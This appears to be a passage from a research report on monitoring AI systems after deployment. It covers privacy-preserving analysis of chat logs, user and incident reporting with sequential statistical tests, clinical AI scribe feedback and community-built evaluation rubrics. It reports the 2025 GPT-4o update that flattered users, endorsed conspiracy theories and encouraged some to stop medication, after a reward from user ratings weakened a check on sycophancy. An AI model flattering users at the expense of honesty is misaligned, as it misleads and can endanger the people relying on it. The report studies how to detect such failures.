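Human factors made up a larger share of practitioners' remarks than of the literature, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that research may be neglecting human factors. This is plausible, since few of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected concerned the interaction between user and output. But the evidence is thin. Rao and colleagues counted remarks in the workshops but papers in the literature, so one talkative group could have skewed the workshop shares. They also found many of the papers by following citations from an initial set that their own experts had helped to choose.

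Participants wanted to know more about users, such as whether they were children, doctors or people in elder care, because that "changes the stakes". One warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The human factors category covers people who interact with a system, so a patient whom a tool ranks last would have to be covered under large-scale impacts. In that category, one participant asked how anyone would notice that certain groups suffer more than their share of adverse events. NIST AI 800-4 records the question but offers no method for answering it, and participants repeatedly asked for such guidance.

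### Chat logs and the people they leave out

Chat logs record what users actually ask, but they also contain many private details, such as illnesses, debts and other people's names. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in conversations with its model Claude without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model records a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software then groups conversations with similar topics, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The system then arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

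Clio has four successive privacy safeguards. The first model is told to leave out private details. Clio then discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. The model that writes the summaries is also told to omit private information, and another model removes any summary that still contains it. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final summaries. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about 49 dollars.

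For monitoring, Clio is best at showing changes in inputs. A new topic, or a sudden growth in the use of one language, would stand out even if nobody had thought to look for it. Anthropic's staff also used Clio to uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam, which no single conversation would have revealed. Clio does not show whether Claude's answers were correct or what users did with them.

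The safeguards can hide a small group, just as suppressing small counts does in published tables. If the minimum is 50 accounts and 30 Dari-speaking patients receive the same dangerous advice, Clio would either discard their conversations or merge them into a larger group about health. The safeguards are also weaker than the first tests suggested. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that private medical details from invented chats could still reach the summaries in a local copy of Clio. In August 2026 Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, presented a pilot that lets outside researchers use it, and reported that independent auditors could not identify any user.

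Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, including every company that builds its own product on Claude, so the results would normally not cover a clinic's ranking tool. Conversations in a chat app may mention a patient, a tenant or a job applicant, but that person is usually not the one typing.

The clinic's own logs contain a little more. For the patient the tool ranked last, they hold her referral letter, the time and her rank. To compare patients' waits and outcomes with those under the old system, the clinic has to link these entries to its appointment records and to hospital admissions. Even then, if she gave up and went to another doctor, her record stops, and the clinic would have to ask her to find out why.

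## Reports from people who use or are subject to AI

In April 2025 ChatGPT users exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, on 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained online that the new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the model encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI responded on 27 April by changing the model's system prompt, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

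OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a model update mostly did well on the company's test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by ratings, preferences and usage, seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good A/B results.

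Users' ratings had probably helped cause the sycophancy. When training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also measured users' immediate approval, so it was poorly suited to detecting the problem. The complaints were more informative because people quoted the replies and explained what was wrong with them.

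OpenAI says it now treats such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results are good. Its account mentions "internal signals" as well as user feedback, so outsiders cannot tell how much the complaints sped up the reversal. The circumstances were also unusually favourable for complaints to have an effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly users, the fault affected people who used the model for many different purposes, and the company could undo it by restoring an older model.

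### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a permanent system for faults that attract less attention. In aggregated individual reporting, people affected by a particular AI system report their experiences with it, and an administrator combines the reports over time and acts when they form a certain pattern. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. They give four examples, of which the loan and ChatGPT schemes are hypothetical:

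| System | Who reports | Who collects | What triggers action | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines in the United States | Vaccinated patients | Two federal health agencies | A side effect appears unusually often | More research, public notice |
| A bank's loan algorithm | Loan applicants | A nonprofit organisation | One group suffers a disproportionate share of harm | Gathering evidence for a discrimination case |
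| An AI scribe | Health workers who use it | The hospital | Clinically important errors recur | Feedback to the supplier, guidance for staff |
| ChatGPT | Its users | OpenAI | Many reports describe the same dangerous behaviour | Return to an earlier version |

Administrators of the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that people report more often than expected, since one patient's chest pain after an injection proves little. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead passes each complaint in its database to the bank concerned, which has to respond. A customer may therefore get a refund while the practice behind the complaint continues. Academic researchers have found patterns in those complaints, so the data would also support the VAERS approach.

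Who runs a reporting system affects what can be done about a report. A developer knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. A clinic can switch off its AI tool or push the supplier to fix it. A charity can go to the press or to court, but it usually knows little about the system beyond what people tell it.

### Incident databases

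Several public databases collect failures of AI, but they mostly record news events. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws on 9,705 entries from the three best known: 7,027 from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. Each entry is based on a news article. In one entry from the AI Incident Database, police in New Orleans used facial recognition software that the city had banned. Such an entry records a questionable use of AI, but not how often the software picks out the wrong person.

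News coverage also determines which harms enter the incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), sudden and dramatic events are more likely to appear than slow or diffuse ones.

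User feedback leaves out people who never used the system, but journalists can write about them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children. In one, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The school's procedure did not require anyone to check the alert before the police responded. A benchmark could have measured how often the detector makes that mistake, but the harm also depended on the school's procedure.

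A count of incidents is a poor measure of whether AI is becoming more harmful. It is the product of three quantities:

number of reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

If use doubles and publicity makes people 20 percent more likely to report a harm, the number of reports rises by a factor of 2.4 even though each use is as safe as before. The bias can also reverse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine.

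Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when users in the United States seek support. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of web traffic to calculate that conversations in which users sought this support rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and failures from 2.4 million to 4 million. On these figures, the failure rate fell from 60 to 33 percent, but the number of people who experienced a failure probably grew.

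The fall in the rate is more an assumption of the calculation than a finding. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of failures by multiplying the number of conversations by failure rates inferred from OpenAI's own tests, which used especially difficult conversations. Failures may be rarer in ordinary conversations, and other companies' chatbots may do better or worse. But even if the true number of failures were a hundredth of the estimate, the database would contain almost none of them.

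### What a group's share of reports can show

Suppose the clinic invites all its patients to report bad experiences with its advice tool. Patients who speak through an interpreter make up 10 percent of patients but send 17.5 percent of the reports. They may be harmed more often, or they may just be more willing to complain. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out when an administrator can infer from such reports that a group is harmed more often.

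Let *s* be the group's share of the reports and *q* its share of the population. By Bayes' rule, *s*/*q* equals the probability that a member of the group reports, divided by the same probability for the whole population. Each of these probabilities is the risk of harm times the number of reports per harm, so

*s*/*q* = *RR* × *k*

where *RR* is the relative risk (the group's risk divided by the average risk) and *k* is the relative report-to-incidence ratio (the group's reports per harm divided by the average number of reports per harm). Reports from people who came to no harm also count, so false reports raise *k*.

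In the clinic, *s*/*q* is 1.75. If the group files at most 25 percent more reports per harm than average, *k* is at most 1.25 and the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4. The clinic can conclude this without knowing how many harms occurred or what fraction patients reported. But it must know the group's share of everyone exposed to the tool and assume the limit on *k*, which it cannot confirm from the reports alone.

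The reasoning works in only one direction, because a harmed group that rarely reports looks normal:

| | Patients | Harms | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an interpreter | 1,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Without an interpreter | 9,000 | 160 | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 100 |

In this example, patients with an interpreter are harmed at twice the average rate (4 percent against 2) but file half as many reports per harm (0.25 against 0.5). These differences cancel out, so the group sends 10 percent of the reports, which matches its share of patients, and the higher rate of harm doesn't show in the report counts. This is likely to happen when people cannot read the complaint form.

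The method also cannot flag a very large group. A group's share of the reports cannot exceed 100 percent, so *s*/*q* can be at most 1/*q*. If women made up 60 percent of the patients and sent every report, the ratio would be 1.67, below 1.75.

### Testing after every report

The clinic wants to detect a problem as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But if it ran an ordinary significance test after every report, chance alone would eventually produce a false alarm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues avoid this with a sequential test, which remains valid however often the clinic checks the results.

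Their preferred version works like a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the interpreter group sends more than 20 percent of the reports, twice its share of the patients. Each report changes the capital *C*:

*C*(new) = *C*(old) × [1 + λ(*x* − β*q*)]

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, β is the degree of over-representation being tested (here 2), and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the capital by 1.4 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20 percent of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can expect no profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 10 is then at most one in ten, so the clinic can raise an alarm at 10 with at most a 10 percent risk of a false one. In the actual test, λ changes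 after each report so that the capital grows quickly when a group is over-represented.

If the clinic tests 29 groups, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for each from 10 to 290. The number of reports needed rises much less steeply, because the capital grows by multiplication. If 40 percent of the reports came from the interpreter group, the capital would typically grow by about 7 percent per report, reaching 10 after about 32 reports and 290 after about 79. Group size affects the speed of detection more than the correction does. When two groups are harmed at the same rate, the test tends to flag the larger one first.

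### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran the test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports in the order VAERS received them, divided them into 29 groups by age and sex, and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share. The betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected.

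The researchers knew in advance which side effect to examine, though an administrator might have identified it in early 2021 from doctors' published case reports. They also had government figures for how many people of each age and sex had received a vaccine. An outside organisation that collects reports about a chatbot or a hiring tool usually has no comparable figures for the people who use it or are subject to it.

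For a harder case, the researchers turned to mortgage applications at three large US lenders in 2019. The harm was refusal of a loan to someone with a healthy ratio of debt to income. They compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Since no reporting system existed, they simulated one in three ways and ran the test on 100 random orderings of the reports. The averages for the betting-style test were:

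| Who mostly reports | Reports before the first alarm (β = 1.2) | True relative risk of the flagged group | Reports before the first alarm (β = 1.8) | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Refused applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

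The test usually flagged groups that did have a high rate of such refusals, even when most reports came from people who did not meet the definition of harm. Those misleading reports made the test raise an alarm sooner, but the groups it flagged were on average slightly less affected. A faster version of the test, whose error guarantee is only approximate, did worse. When β was 1.6 and most reports came from applicants with poor finances, the groups it flagged had an average risk only 5 percent above normal.

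In all three simulations, a refused applicant's chance of reporting depended only on their finances, so refused Black and white applicants in the same financial position were equally likely to report. The simulations therefore left out the most worrying possibility, that people with the most reason to report are the least likely to do so.

### Doctors' feedback on AI scribes

Reporting can be very uneven. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments from doctors at a large US hospital system on the AI scribe Abridge. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used it in 50,123 consultations. Only 55 of them left written feedback, on 467 consultations (0.93 percent), and one doctor wrote 151 of the comments.

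The largest cluster, 18.5 percent of the safety-related comments, concerned medication, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and missing instructions for reducing a dose gradually. Other doctors complained that the tool had invented diagnoses or confused the patient with a relative in the room. A hospital can act on such comments at once, for example by telling staff to check every dose.

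The comments are much less useful for measuring how common each error is. The second-largest cluster concerned sleep medicine and seems to come mainly from one specialist who commented often. The tool may be bad at sleep medicine, or that doctor may just be conscientious about feedback. The researchers tried a simple correction for unusually active reporters, but it did not work.

The 415 doctors who wrote nothing may have found few errors, or may have corrected them without telling anyone. There is some reason to suspect the latter, because Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, another US health system, said that its evaluations of AI scribes had found multiple errors per consultation (Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*). But many of those errors may be trivial, and the products may differ. Patients, who would be the ones to take a wrong dose, had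 no part in this feedback channel.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

People also describe their experiences without being asked. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. Software found recurring themes without a list prepared in advance, and a language model then labelled each post.

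Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support grew from 0.7 percent of the total in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship grew from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent in April 2025. Both began to rise around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers do not claim that the model caused the increase, because OpenAI introduced other features, such as memory, at about the same time.

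They then asked how early someone could have noticed. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, applies a sequential test like the one described above to the share of posts on each theme, and finds new themes when the old ones no longer describe the posts well. When they ran it on the historical data, it raised an alarm about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update.

This early warning is less impressive than its date suggests. The researchers chose to watch the therapy theme when they already knew it had become important. The method would also have raised an alarm about gratitude towards ChatGPT at a similar time, and it is hard to say which of the two someone monitoring the posts in 2024 would have taken seriously. With the themes found in March 2023, the therapy test never raised an alarm. The subject was also already known. OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in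 its safety document for GPT-4o in August 2024, and newspapers were writing about chatbot therapy that autumn. The posts would have added evidence that this use was growing.

A theme can become more common in Reddit posts without an increase in harm. A fifth of the posts solely about therapy described a positive effect on the writer's life. People also post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings, so posts about programming grew rarer as programming became a routine use of AI. Reddit's users are younger, whiter, more male and more educated than the general population.

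For the same reason, posts can show how much a use matters to people when usage figures do not. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints on the forum (30 percent) involved emotional support or attachment. The following month, OpenAI's own economists estimated that such uses made up about 2 percent of messages. A company that looked only at message counts could easily have underestimated the reaction.

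### People who stay silent

The most common remedy for under-reporting is to make reporting easier. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest a report button at the end of each interaction, advertising, payment for reports that prove correct, and telling people what changed because of their reports. Nobody knows which of these works best for AI, because no such public system is in mainstream use. VAERS receives mandatory reports from manufacturers and health workers as well as voluntary ones. But compulsory reporting also has gaps. *General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines the US database of adverse events for about 950 devices with AI functions and finds it insufficient for judging their safety.

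An administrator can also estimate the reporting rate and correct for it. The clinic could phone 500 randomly chosen patients who use an interpreter. At the rates in the table above, about 20 would have been harmed and 5 of those would have reported it. The estimated reporting rate would be 25 percent, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is a weak basis for correction. But the same calls would also measure the harm rate directly, as 20 in 500. The clinic might do better to use reports to learn which harms to ask about, and calls to find out how common they are. Mengesha and colleagues similarly recommend surveys and data from providers for harms that are too private or diffuse for people to report.

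Some people do not report problems because they do not know that AI was involved. A patient whom a clinic's AI tool ranked last, for example, might notice only that she waited four months. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, a Stanford University policy brief by Gailmard, Spence and Ho, proposes collecting reports from developers and downstream users, and she is neither. Telling patients that a tool ranks them would help, though many will not read the notice.

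It may be better to ask people what they experienced and let the administrator determine the cause. People can report a side effect to VAERS without knowing whether the vaccine caused it. The clinic could invite all patients to report harmful delays, then compare the reports with the tool's rankings. Only an organisation that holds both sets of records can make this comparison.

### False reports and dull problems

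A small campaign can distort a small group's figures. If 10 people sent false reports in the name of the interpreter group in the table, the group's share of reports would rise from 10 in 100 to 20 in 110, or 18 percent, and *s*/*q* would pass 1.75. Reports prompted by the same social media post also violate the test's assumption that reports are independent.

To limit false or repeated reports, administrators can verify a random sample, count each person only once, or require a link to a real interaction with the system. Verification is probably the safest option because it also yields an estimate of how many reports are false. Requiring a chat transcript would deter people who want to keep their conversations private and exclude people affected by the system who never used it. Even a genuine complaint can be irrelevant to what is being measured, as when a social network user objects to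 a moderation decision that followed the rules.

Complaints on social media work best for problems that make entertaining posts. Sycophancy was easy to demonstrate and often funny, and likes and reposts roughly indicated how many people had encountered it. In the same period, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines, but OpenAI did not respond as quickly as it had to sycophancy. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that this was partly because Reddit and the press presented the accounts as individual stories, though they acknowledge that the problem was also harder to fix. An AI scribe that sometimes omits instructions for reducing a dose would probably get even less attention.

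For such problems, organisers can recruit people and collect the same data from each. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to install RegretsReporter, a browser extension for flagging YouTube videos they regretted watching. The foundation found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people in non-English-speaking countries fared worst. FairFare, which pools pay data from ride-hailing drivers, has helped them organise and has influenced legislation.

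Independent projects like these often depend on grants, and some close when the money runs out. UberCheats, an extension that checked whether couriers were paid correctly, no longer exists. Developers have the money and far more detailed records, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they have little incentive to share what they find. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's study but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations as a result.

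## Measures built with affected communities

Reports from individuals cover only what people notice and choose to submit. A community can also help decide what evaluators measure before anyone complains. Blind people, for example, can say how AI-generated images should depict them, even if they have never used an image generator.

### From a workshop to a repeatable test

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, worked with three communities to evaluate pictures of six objects. One was the guide cane, which blind people hold diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. Turning their views of it into a measurement that can reveal a decline takes six steps:

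1. The researchers recruited blind and low-vision people in the UK for hour-long online workshops.
2. They worked out with participants what the concept meant. The researchers started from the vague term "cultural appropriateness". Participants said of ten pictures whether each could represent the cane to the general public, and why.
3. The researchers turned the reasons that participants shared into yes-or-no criteria. For example, the cane must have white sections and a tip at the bottom, and must not have a curved handle.
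4. They scored new pictures. A picture counts as appropriate only if it meets every criterion.
5. They compared scores with participants' own judgments.
6. Evaluators repeat the scoring, with the same criteria, on each new version of the system.

The sixth step shows a decline if fewer pictures pass after an update. Johnson and colleagues stopped before that step. They applied their criteria to five image generators but did not follow any of them over time.

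Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a way to organise the sixth step. The Participation Ledger is a machine-readable record that links each contribution from the public to the change it led to and to a "test of change", which has fixed inputs, a description of expected behaviour and a scoring procedure others can repeat. In Mushkani's example, people at a planning workshop notice that AI pictures of a waterfront promenade leave out continuous wheelchair paths. The developers change the prompt template, and participants write a scoring guide for a fixed set of prompts. Version 1 of the model passes the test but version 2 fails, so a community representative has the feature paused until the model passes again.

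This example is hypothetical. Mushkani checked that sample entries fit the ledger's data format and studied documents from four urban AI projects, but reports no use of the ledger in a working public service. The documents suggest a need for such a ledger, since none fully explained which contribution had led to which change, and only one specified what the project paid participants.

A test of change also needs enough cases. Suppose 90 percent of a model's promenade pictures include a proper path, and the test requires 18 passes out of 20. An unchanged model will fail about one run in three, and a model whose true share has dropped to 80 percent will still pass about one run in five. With 200 pictures and a pass mark of 170, the unchanged model will fail only about 1 percent of runs, and the worse one will pass about 5 percent. But someone has to score 200 pictures for every version, so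 researchers want AI models to do the scoring.

### Pictures of six cultural objects

Johnson and colleagues had 27 participants: 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write its own criteria for each object. Its criteria for a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing braille, included a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its criteria for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. Four of the five image generators left out the membrane in every picture, so an evaluator using GPT-4o's criteria could have missed the fault.

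Some of the participants' criteria were preferences, which no reference photograph could have supplied. Real notetaking devices have either an ordinary or a braille keyboard, and blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille version.

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could apply the communities' criteria. For each object, the model and a member of the team scored the same 50 pictures. The last column is simple arithmetic and does not come from the paper.

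| Object | Appropriate, according to the researcher | Appropriate, according to GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if a judge rejected every picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

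Most of the pictures were bad, so a judge that rejected everything would have done at least as well as GPT-4o, whose agreement was 78 to 88 percent, on every object except the cane. GPT-4o was reliable on colour (98 percent agreement on whether a cane was white) and poor on shape and arrangement (39 percent on whether the braille cells were valid). A newer model might do better, but evaluators would have to check it on each criterion.

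These errors can hide a decline in the share of good pictures. GPT-4o accepted 76 percent of the good drum pictures and about 15 percent of the bad ones. If *p* is the true share of good pictures, GPT-4o accepts 0.76*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*) of all pictures. When *p* falls by half, from 10 to 5 percent, the accepted share falls only from 21 to 18 percent, or one or two pictures in 50.

The agreement figures also compare GPT-4o with the researcher who led the writing of the criteria, not with the community. The researchers' scoring matched the majority of participants on more than 80 percent of the workshop pictures. This match is weaker support than it seems, because the criteria came from discussing those same pictures, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge.

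### Scorers trained on a community's ratings

A list of criteria can miss what matters about a whole scene. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports an attempt to learn a community's overall judgment instead. Three disability organisations took part, one for blind people in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya and one for little people in the United States. Each collected 400 photographs that showed its members as they wished to appear. One person from each organisation, the community lead, then rated up to 300 AI-generated pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers used these ratings to train a small AI model, the "community scorer", to predict how the lead would rate a new picture.

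They tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new pictures per community, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Method | Blind people, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between picture and prompt) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore (an AI model's rating of that match) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
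| Same model as the scorer, without training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

If ties are ignored, a tau of 0.22 means that the scorer and the lead put 61 percent of pairs of pictures in the same order, and 0.50 means 75 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The scorers clearly did better than the untrained model, but their advantage over LLaVAScore, the best standard measure overall, was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three communities.

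The standard measures mostly depend on whether a picture matches its prompt. The lead for blind people in Kenya cared whether learners had their hands on the device, whether they sat among sighted classmates, and whether the classroom looked Kenyan. A picture that showed all this well would get a high rating even if the device was slightly wrong. Under Johnson and colleagues' rule, one wrong feature would fail a picture of the device. Evaluators therefore need to agree with the community on whether a single fault should fail a picture.

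The scorers were already useful for filtering. They let through 20 to 50 percent of the pictures that the leads considered bad, compared with 95 to 100 percent for the untrained model, and kept 69 to 90 percent of the good ones. However, the researchers had tried to remove the most offensive pictures, such as one of a blind person wearing a blindfold, before the leads saw them, so it is unknown how the scorers would rate those.

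Monitoring is harder because the lead's standards can change. When the lead for the blind organisation rated some pictures again six months later, agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, where 1 is perfect. The lead had become more or less sensitive to certain errors. An organisation that rates each new version should therefore include some old pictures, as the clinic did with old replies to check its reviewing doctor.

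### A community audit without scores

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of the organisation Queer in AI that produced a list of harms. The 16 queer participants split into four groups, and each group spent 30 minutes on one of four cases: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that earns money from personalised advertising, a filter for sexually explicit images, or the work of labelling hateful material to train content filters. The groups sorted the harms into four categories: content, conduct, contact and contract (which covers matters such as terms of use).

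Testing only a system's outputs would miss several of these harms. For example, a test of the free chatbot's answers would not cover the advertisements for conversion therapy that someone might see after telling it they are gay. The group that examined the image filter asked who had defined "sexually explicit". A filter could follow its official definition perfectly and still unfairly remove drag performers' pictures, because the definition is biased.

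Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their audit with a standard one, so it cannot show that a standard audit would have missed these harms. They also did not use an automated judge or measure agreement between participants, who discussed types of system instead of real products. All four groups traced harms to early decisions about a system's purpose and data, but they had filled in the same worksheet, which included questions about those decisions.

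The results are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test. An evaluator could submit matched pictures of drag performers and other stage performers to a real filter, compare the removal rates, and repeat the test after each update.

### Samiksha, a large evaluation in India

The largest of these projects is Samiksha, a programme of the data company Karya, the Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft Research India. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, the programme responds to the risk that countries in the Global South will deploy AI at scale without the means to evaluate it.

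*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot on health advice. Five civil society organisations described what people ask about and what makes a good answer. Fifteen paid workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One question was whether papaya leaves help against dengue fever, and another was whether a woman could hope for a vaginal birth after a Caesarean. Twenty-three native speakers rated the answers of three language models.

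Two AI judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, rated the same answers. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human ratings, which means that one set of scores accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the other. Noise in the human ratings may explain part of the low correlation with them. But the judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, while people marked answers down for missing information and awkward language. In direct comparisons, GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's answers and people preferred Qwen3's, though GPT-4o and people agreed on which model was worst.

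The full evaluation in *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, has 23,785 questions in 11 languages on health, law, education and finance. Its organisers consulted 14 civil society organisations and collected about 150,000 human assessments. People rated 14 models, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct came first with an average of 2.68 on a scale from 1 to 3. The gap between the best and worst model was 0.4 points in Indian English but 0.73 in Assamese, so an English score is little help in predicting how a model will do in Assamese.

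The evaluators also noticed faults that a translated benchmark could easily miss. Some models answered Bengali questions as if the person lived in Bangladesh and recommended payment services from there. The models had no information about the person's location, so Bhat and colleagues suggest that asking for it would have been a better reply to such local questions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 came last when people rated answers one at a time, but second when they chose between two answers. The scoring rule may partly explain the difference. For content and for language, evaluators ticked faults on a list, and an answer with two faults got the lowest score, however useful it was. GPT-5's answers were often long and full of jargon, which gave evaluators more faults to tick. A buyer who saw only one of the two rankings would have thought the community's view was more settled than it was.

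### An average that hides a split

Suppose the clinic asks 100 Dari-speaking patients to rate its tool's replies from 1 to 5. Eighty of them read Dari easily, and 20 need someone to read the replies aloud. An update makes the replies longer and more thorough.

| | 80 who read easily | 20 who need a reader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | All give 4 | All give 4 | 4.0 |
| After the update | 40 give 5, 40 give 4 | All give 2 | 4.0 |

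The average stays the same, although the second group's rating has halved. A majority vote would hide the split too, since 80 percent of patients still give at least 4. The standard deviation would rise from 0 to 1.1, showing that something had changed, but the clinic would need a separate average for each group to see which group's ratings had fallen.

An automated judge that learned the majority's view could match it every time and still be wrong about the other 20. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports a similar problem. When human raters disagree, comparing an AI judge with their pooled label often makes the judge seem at least as good as a person.

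Greater accuracy would not resolve this disagreement, because the patients want different things. The clinic could offer a short version of each reply, or require every update to meet a minimum rating for each group.

Real consultations have the same difficulty. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' workshops disagreed about 33 percent of the pictures. They were divided, for instance, over whether a cane with red reflective tape was a fair representation, so the researchers left the tape out of the criteria. In the Samiksha pilot, one organisation wanted answers to be reassuring even if they were slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

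Dropping disputed criteria makes a measure more stable, but Johnson and colleagues concede that doing so can reproduce the dominant view. The community scorers rely on one lead, so their ratings contain no record of dissent. For monitoring, it may be better to keep disputed criteria and report them separately, so that changes that matter to a minority remain visible.

### Who speaks for the community

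The projects took three approaches to representing communities. Johnson and colleagues treated participants as individuals with relevant experience and did not claim that they spoke for a wider community. The community scorers relied on organisations and their chosen leads. The lead for the blind people's organisation in Kenya, which represents more than 3,000 learners, consulted over 50 people in three months before rating anything. Samiksha combined organisations with paid workers, and the organisations' representatives insisted that their own observations could not replace those of users. The clinic's interpreters are in a similar position, since they know a great deal about patients' difficulties but do not have to live with the results.

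The people consulted often differ from those most at risk. The 15 workers who wrote the pilot's health questions, including those about the care of old people, were between 19 and 36 years old. All but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. The participants in the queer audit were at an AI conference and had technical backgrounds. Johnson and colleagues recruited through their own networks and held every workshop in English, including those for people from Kerala and Tamil Nadu.

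Pay affects who can take part. Johnson and colleagues paid participants £75 in the UK and 500 rupees, roughly £5, in India. The civil society organisations in Samiksha received no pay for their time, which favours organisations with staff to spare.

A consultation can at least include people who are missing from usage logs. The clinic could invite patients its tool ranked low, as long as it tells them about the ranking first. They might care less about the average wait than about whether anyone had read their referral letter, and the clinic could then start recording whether each letter was read.

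### Stated views and experience

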